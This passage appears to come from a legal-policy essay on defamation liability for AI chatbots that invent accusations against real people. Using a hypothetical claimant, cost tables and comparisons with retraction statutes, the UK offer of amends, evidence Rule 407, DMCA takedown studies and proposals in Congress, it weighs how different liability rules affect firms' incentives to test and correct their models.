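A name block is much cheaper than a good filter. Suppose the block costs $500 to install and stops all 500 monthly answers about Ms Lind, 490 of which are harmless. Each harmless answer is worth $4 to the person who asked, but only five cents to the firm.

| Cost over 24 months | Filter | Name block |
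|---|---|---|
| To the firm | $20,000 | about $1,100 |
| To users who lose useful answers | $0 | about $47,000 |
| Total | $20,000 | about $48,000 |

The firm will choose the block even though the filter is better for everyone else. Letting Ms Lind claim for more of the harm does not change this choice, because both corrections avoid the same liability.

The improved second version gives 2.5 false answers a month, so the harm over 24 months is $24,000. The block now costs twice the harm it prevents, but the firm would still install it if Ms Lind could claim just 5% of that harm.

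Volokh predicts in *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* (The Volokh Conspiracy) that fear of lawsuits will lead companies to limit answers that name real people, depriving users of accurate information. Competition may discourage companies from limiting answers too much, since users who get no answer can go to a rival, but defamation law gives users no claim when the software withholds a true answer.

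### Five rules compared

Three possible rules treat the release, the version or the answer as the act that counts. A fourth would make the firm liable only for answers it gives after someone has told it of the error. A fifth would have each claimant bring one suit over all the false answers so far, and every new false answer that reached a reader would restart the one-year period for the whole series. This rule resembles the continuing-tort doctrine.

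| Rule | Care before release | Correction after release | Number of suits | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release only | Some, if people are likely to discover errors in time | No incentive once the period has ended | Few | Test records from before the release |
| Each version | The same, for every version | No incentive once that version's period has ended | Up to one per claimant for each version | Test records for each version |
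| Each answer | Strong | Strong for as long as false answers continue | Possibly many | Logs of individual answers |
| Each answer after notice | Weak | Strong for reported errors only | Fewer, if firms correct promptly | The complaint and the firm's response |
| One claim with a renewing period | Strong | Strongest | One per claimant, unless errors continue after judgment | Logs going back to the release |

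The release rule appeals to developers because it gives them an end date, and an insurer can estimate the cost of a fixed period more easily than an open one. Its supporters can also argue that it encourages developers to focus on testing, but a developer that expects most people to discover errors too late has little to fear from careless testing. Ms Lind, for example, learned of the accusation after 15 months, when her year had already ended.

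The answer rule makes early care more valuable, because every error that survives testing can produce new claims for years. How much more valuable depends on what counts as fault. A commentary by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI 2025) praises the *Walters* judgment for giving companies a reason to warn users and reduce errors. Eric Goldman's blog points out that judging care by industry practice is difficult because OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the standard, which smaller companies may be unable to match. Once a firm's overall error rate is acceptable, a general standard also gives it no reason to do more for Ms Lind.

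The renewing rule is the only one of the five under which correcting the model also limits liability for past answers. After 13 months the model has given about 130 false answers, which did $52,000 of harm. Under the answer rule, claims over the oldest answers expire month by month whatever the firm does. Under the renewing rule, claims over all 130 remain open until a year after the last false answer, so they expire only if the firm stops the false answers.

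The rule would need limits. Answers that Ms Lind or her friends obtained only to renew the period should not count. If a filter let one false answer through every two months, the series would never end, so a court might treat a thoroughly tested correction as its end. If she won, she would also have to be free to sue over later answers. Otherwise the firm could pay her once and let the false answers continue.

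Both rules that depend on individual answers give a firm a reason to delete its logs. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* advises companies to keep a detailed audit trail, which can show good faith and may reduce punitive damages. But Ms Lind could use the same logs to find out how many people read the accusation. If the firm deleted them after receiving her complaint, a court could reasonably estimate the number from tests and resolve any doubt in her favour.

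### Better versions and unreported errors

The version rule can penalise improvement. Suppose the first version is more than a year old, so nobody can sue over it any longer. Replacing it with the second version would reduce the false answers from 10 a month to 2.5 and prevent $72,000 of harm over 24 months. But it would also start a new one-year period for suing, during which the second version would give about 30 false answers and cause $12,000 of harm. If Ms Lind claims half of that, the firm pays $6,000 on top of the cost of training, whereas it would pay nothing if it kept the old version.

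The American aviation statute avoids this problem by restarting the period only for harm that the new part causes. Under a similar rule for models, a version that accuses Ms Lind less often than the old one would not give her a new claim.

Liability after notice can discourage a firm from looking for errors. Suppose a firm's model makes false accusations against 100 people, of whom 10 complain. The firm must deal with those 10 complaints whether or not it tests the model. If it does test and finds the other 90 errors, and its own discovery counts as notice, it must correct them or face up to 90 more claims. At $200 each, the corrections would cost $18,000. If only outside complaints counted as notice, the firm could test without adding to its liability, but it could also knowingly leave the 90 accusations in place.

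A combination of two rules would work better. The law could give a firm a short period to correct errors it finds itself, without liability for answers given during that period, and treat a failure to run reasonable tests as negligence. The firm would then face less legal risk by looking for errors than by not looking.

### Asking for a retraction first

Some laws reward correction directly. A retraction statute limits what a claimant can recover unless she first asks the publisher to correct the statement. Georgia has such a rule for punitive damages, which punish the defendant and come on top of compensation. As Loeb & Loeb note, Mark Walters could not have recovered punitive damages from OpenAI because he never asked the company to correct or retract ChatGPT's answer.

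Requiring a request for correction gives the firm a chance to act before legal fees grow, and leaves a dated record that it knew of the error. The burden on the claimant is small if the law is clear about what counts as a request. In December 2023, Robert Starbuck posted on X asking Google to retract and correct Bard's output, but a court might want a more formal and specific request.

Retraction works better for newspapers than for chatbots because a newspaper can print a correction that reaches roughly the same readers as the original story. A deployer can stop the accusation from appearing again, but the people who have already read it saw it in separate private conversations. To message them, the deployer would have to search users' chats for Ms Lind's name, and people who read a search summary without logging in would never get the message. A retraction statute for AI should therefore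 specify whether the firm must inform past readers or only prevent new false answers.

### The British offer of amends

The UK's *Defamation Act 1996* lets a publisher that has made a mistake make a formal offer of amends. The publisher must make the offer in writing before serving a defence in court. The offer commits the publisher to make a suitable correction and a sufficient apology, and to pay compensation and costs.

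If the claimant accepts, she can't sue that publisher over the statement. If the two sides can't agree on the amount, a judge sets it on the same principles as ordinary damages, and may lower or raise it depending on how good the correction and apology are.

If she refuses the offer, it is normally a complete defence, but a publisher that relies on it must give up all its other defences. A judge in a 2004 Court of Appeal case, quoted in Swan Turton's *Court of Appeal ruling on the offer of amends defence*, said the purpose was to encourage "the sensible compromise of defamation proceedings" without an expensive trial.

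A publisher loses the defence if it knew, or had reason to believe, that the statement was false and defamatory and referred to the claimant. The law presumes that it did not know, so the claimant has to prove otherwise. If each answer is a publication, the firm could use the defence for the answers it gave before Ms Lind's letter of 1 June 2026, but probably not for the 30 or so that followed. It would therefore have a strong reason to correct the model quickly. If the release is the only publication and a court looks at what the firm knew on that day, the firm could ignore her letter for months and still have the defence.

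The offer covers a statement that the publisher has already made. A deployer could apologise sincerely, and its chatbot could still repeat the accusation the next day. An offer about a chatbot would be worth accepting only if it included a tested filter as well as an apology.

The same Act has a cheaper procedure for clear cases. If no defence has a realistic prospect of success, a judge can decide the claim without a full trial, order a correction and apology, prohibit further publication and award up to £10,000. That would suit many people in Ms Lind's position, whose losses are too small to justify years of litigation. In 2022, Scotland replaced the sections on offers of amends with its own defamation statute.

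### Later repairs as evidence

A firm may hesitate to repair its model if a jury will hear about the repair and take it as an admission. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence reduces that fear. If a measure taken after an injury would have made that injury less likely, the claimant cannot use the measure to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. A court may still admit evidence of the measure for other purposes, such as to show that a precaution was feasible or that the defendant controlled the product, if the defendant disputes that point.

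If the firm installs its filter in July 2026, Ms Lind cannot use it to prove to a jury that the firm was careless in May. But if the firm argues that no filter could have caught the accusation, she can use the July filter to show that one could.

The rule gives the firm limited protection because it covers only measures taken after the harm. If each answer is a separate wrong, the rule covers the July filter in a claim over a May answer but not in a claim over an August one. Ms Lind could then cite the filter in the August claim, perhaps to argue that the firm knew of the problem and chose too narrow a filter. The protection is wider if the whole series counts as one wrong that dates from the release.

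Courts also disagree about what the rule covers. *Limiting Limited Liability* (McQuillan, 2023) notes that the phrase "subsequent remedial measures" appears only in the rule's title and that the rule does not define it. According to *§ 13.03 "Remedial Measures" Defined*, the rule covers adding safety devices, changing warnings or designs, and dismissing employees, but generally not reviews or studies after an accident. It would therefore protect an AI firm's new filter, but probably not the internal report explaining why the filter was needed. The firm's engineers may then prefer to fix the problem without writing down what caused it, which makes the next error harder to prevent.

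Apologies carry a similar risk. Bot Mutiny reports that James Keene's complaint against Google alleges the company apologised to him privately and blamed an unknown error by its AI. He now cites the apology as evidence that Google knew the statements were false during the 17 months he says it left them uncorrected. An apology doesn't make a false answer less likely, so Rule 407 is unlikely to cover it, though other rules protect offers to settle.

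State courts have their own rules of evidence. Under *Rule 407 Texas Rules of Evidence*, a manufacturer's written notice to a buyer about a defect is admissible to prove the defect. A Texas developer that warned its customers in writing about dangerous answers could therefore create evidence against itself, while a silent repair would not be admitted. The rule helps injured buyers prove their claims, but it also discourages developers from giving warnings that would protect everyone else.

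### What copyright notices suggest about blocking

American copyright law has used a notice system since 1998. Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act protects an online service from liability for its users' infringements if, among other conditions, the service promptly removes material after a copyright owner complains. The user can send a counter-notice asking the service to restore the material.

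The largest body of evidence on how the system works comes from Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*. They interviewed or surveyed nearly three dozen services and senders of notices. With a team of graduate researchers, they also examined a random sample from more than 108 million removal requests, most of them sent to Google's web search over six months. Their main findings were:

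- Nearly 30% of the requests were of questionable validity.
- In one request out of 25, the material did not match the work whose copyright the sender claimed.
- About one in 14 raised a question of fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without permission.
- Nobody in the samples had used a counter-notice.

The researchers also examined requests to Google's image search, which came mostly from individuals and small businesses. Of these requests, 70% raised serious questions. One person sent 53% of the requests, and all of that person's requests were probably invalid. Without them, the share raising serious questions would have been about 36%.

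These figures count doubtful requests, not lawful pages that were removed. Almost all the requests in the sample went to one company, and Google helped fund the work, although the researchers say it had no influence on the methods or results. A post on a University of Akron blog dismisses the study as overblown and based on incomplete data. The criticism of the data is fair if the 30% figure is applied to the whole internet, but incomplete data does not explain the mismatched requests.

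The 30% figure can't be used to predict how many complaints about AI answers will be unfounded, because companies send most copyright requests automatically, while people who complain about a false accusation usually do so one at a time and about themselves. The image search requests are the closer comparison, and they show how much one determined sender can distort a system. Copyright requests can also be harder to check than a complaint about an invented court case, because they may raise questions of ownership and fair use.

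Over-removal could be worse with AI in one respect. The author of a deleted web page may notice and object, although few do. If a man with a genuine fraud conviction persuades a deployer to block all mention of it, the missing answer has no author to object, and users who ask about him will not know that anything is missing. The financial incentive to remove material is the same in both systems, because removal is cheap and refusal is risky. Public records of what deployers block, with names removed where necessary, would help outsiders find mistakes. Urban and colleagues recommend a central, searchable collection of copyright notices for similar reasons, as well as higher penalties for people who send bogus ones.

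### Proposals based on notice

Volokh would make notice central to claims of knowing falsehood. Once someone has told an AI company that its program is inventing quotations or crimes, the company would have to take reasonable steps to block them. Those steps would protect it from such claims even if some of the inventions still got through. If the accusation came from a credible source and the subject disputes it, Volokh is inclined not to require the company to investigate.

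He admits that such filters are imperfect, but he thinks a company whose model can pass a bar exam should have to prove that the model can't recognise an accusation of embezzlement. This argument is stronger now because language models have improved greatly since he wrote.

The James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs into Existing Law* proposes a stricter test for claimants. The claimant's notice would have to identify the exact prompt and output and explain why the statement is false. The claimant would also have to show that they suffered actual harm and that the company failed to act within a reasonable time. Users who put the accusation into the prompt would be responsible for it.

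These conditions would stop many weak claims, but requiring the exact prompt is hard to justify. Ms Lind may know only that an employer read the accusation somewhere in a chat, while the deployer has the logs. A company could also correct the answer to that one prompt and leave the accusation in answers to other prompts. More generally, liability that begins with a complaint doesn't help people who never learn what the model's answers to others contain about them, and it gives a developer little reason to take care before release.

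Volokh also gives arguments against wider liability, including liability for negligent design. Even claims that fail are expensive to defend against, and juries may misjudge technical evidence. Insurers may refuse to cover AI companies, and the richest can survive without cover but their new competitors may not. Congress could respond with immunity, as it did for websites in section 230, or courts could limit negligent design claims to physical harm and property damage. He replies that the same objections apply to other industries, which are still liable for the injuries they cause. In Ms Lind's case, immunity would reduce the avoided liability to zero and leave her dependent on the firm's goodwill or its fear of bad publicity.

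### The American Law Institute's project

In October 2024 the American Law Institute announced a project to draft principles on civil liability for AI, in *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, leads the project with Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale. Geistfeld said there were too few court decisions to summarise in a Restatement, so the Institute would offer guidance to judges and legislators. The project was still at the draft stage in June 2026, when its advisers were due to meet, according to the Institute's page for *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*.

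The American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* covers bodily injury and property damage and leaves defamation to the new Restatement. That keeps the project manageable, but both kinds of case may involve the same model and the same filter. If separate groups of scholars decide what counts as the deployer's wrongful act, they could date it differently for advice to take a dangerous dose and for a false accusation in the same conversation.

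A central question for such a project is whether claimants should have to prove fault. Many scholars think claimants will rarely be able to, because it is hard to explain why a model gave a particular answer. They therefore favour strict liability for companies that sell AI commercially. In the calculation above, this would raise the share of the harm that people can claim for, so more corrections would save the company more than they cost. Geistfeld objects that these scholars overlook how wider liability would substantially increase the cost of compensating people through insurance. His objection is a reason to compare the whole cost of each system, but it does not make fault easier to prove for someone with a good claim.

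On its page *American Law Institute*, ATRA, a group that campaigns to limit civil liability, accuses the Institute of moving from scholarship to advocacy and proposing new forms of liability. It cites projects on consumer contracts and other parts of tort law. The accusation has little force against the AI project so far, because the project's leader has doubts about strict liability.

### Proposals in Congress

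Several American proposals would create duties by statute. One of them, the Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm. It would override some state laws on AI, but Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) points out that a clause preserving general state law may leave many of those laws in place. A company could then face 50 state duties as well as the federal one, although the draft was meant to prevent this.

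*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to combine a duty of care with a power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws. Blocking a model before release works even if no victim ever sues, so it makes sense for very large dangers, but it is far too blunt for an error that affects 2% of the answers about one person. If the override displaced ordinary state negligence claims, it could remove an incentive to correct models that had already passed the government's review.

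Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act concerns harm by AI agents, according to Wu. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate plan for catastrophic risks on the day she presented it. Trahan's draft would make lawsuits easier, so people would seek compensation for a larger share of harm, but it would also raise the cost of defending against weak claims, which is Volokh's main worry.

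The research institute LawAI recommends that Congress require companies to monitor their systems after deployment, report harms and respond to them. It also favours joint and several liability, and limits on powerful developers' use of indemnity clauses to avoid responsibility. A duty to monitor would remove the advantage a firm gains under a notice rule by not looking for errors. Small deployers would find the cost hardest to bear, and thorough monitoring may require companies to search conversations their users consider private. For open-weight models, the duty would have to apply to whoever runs the copies.
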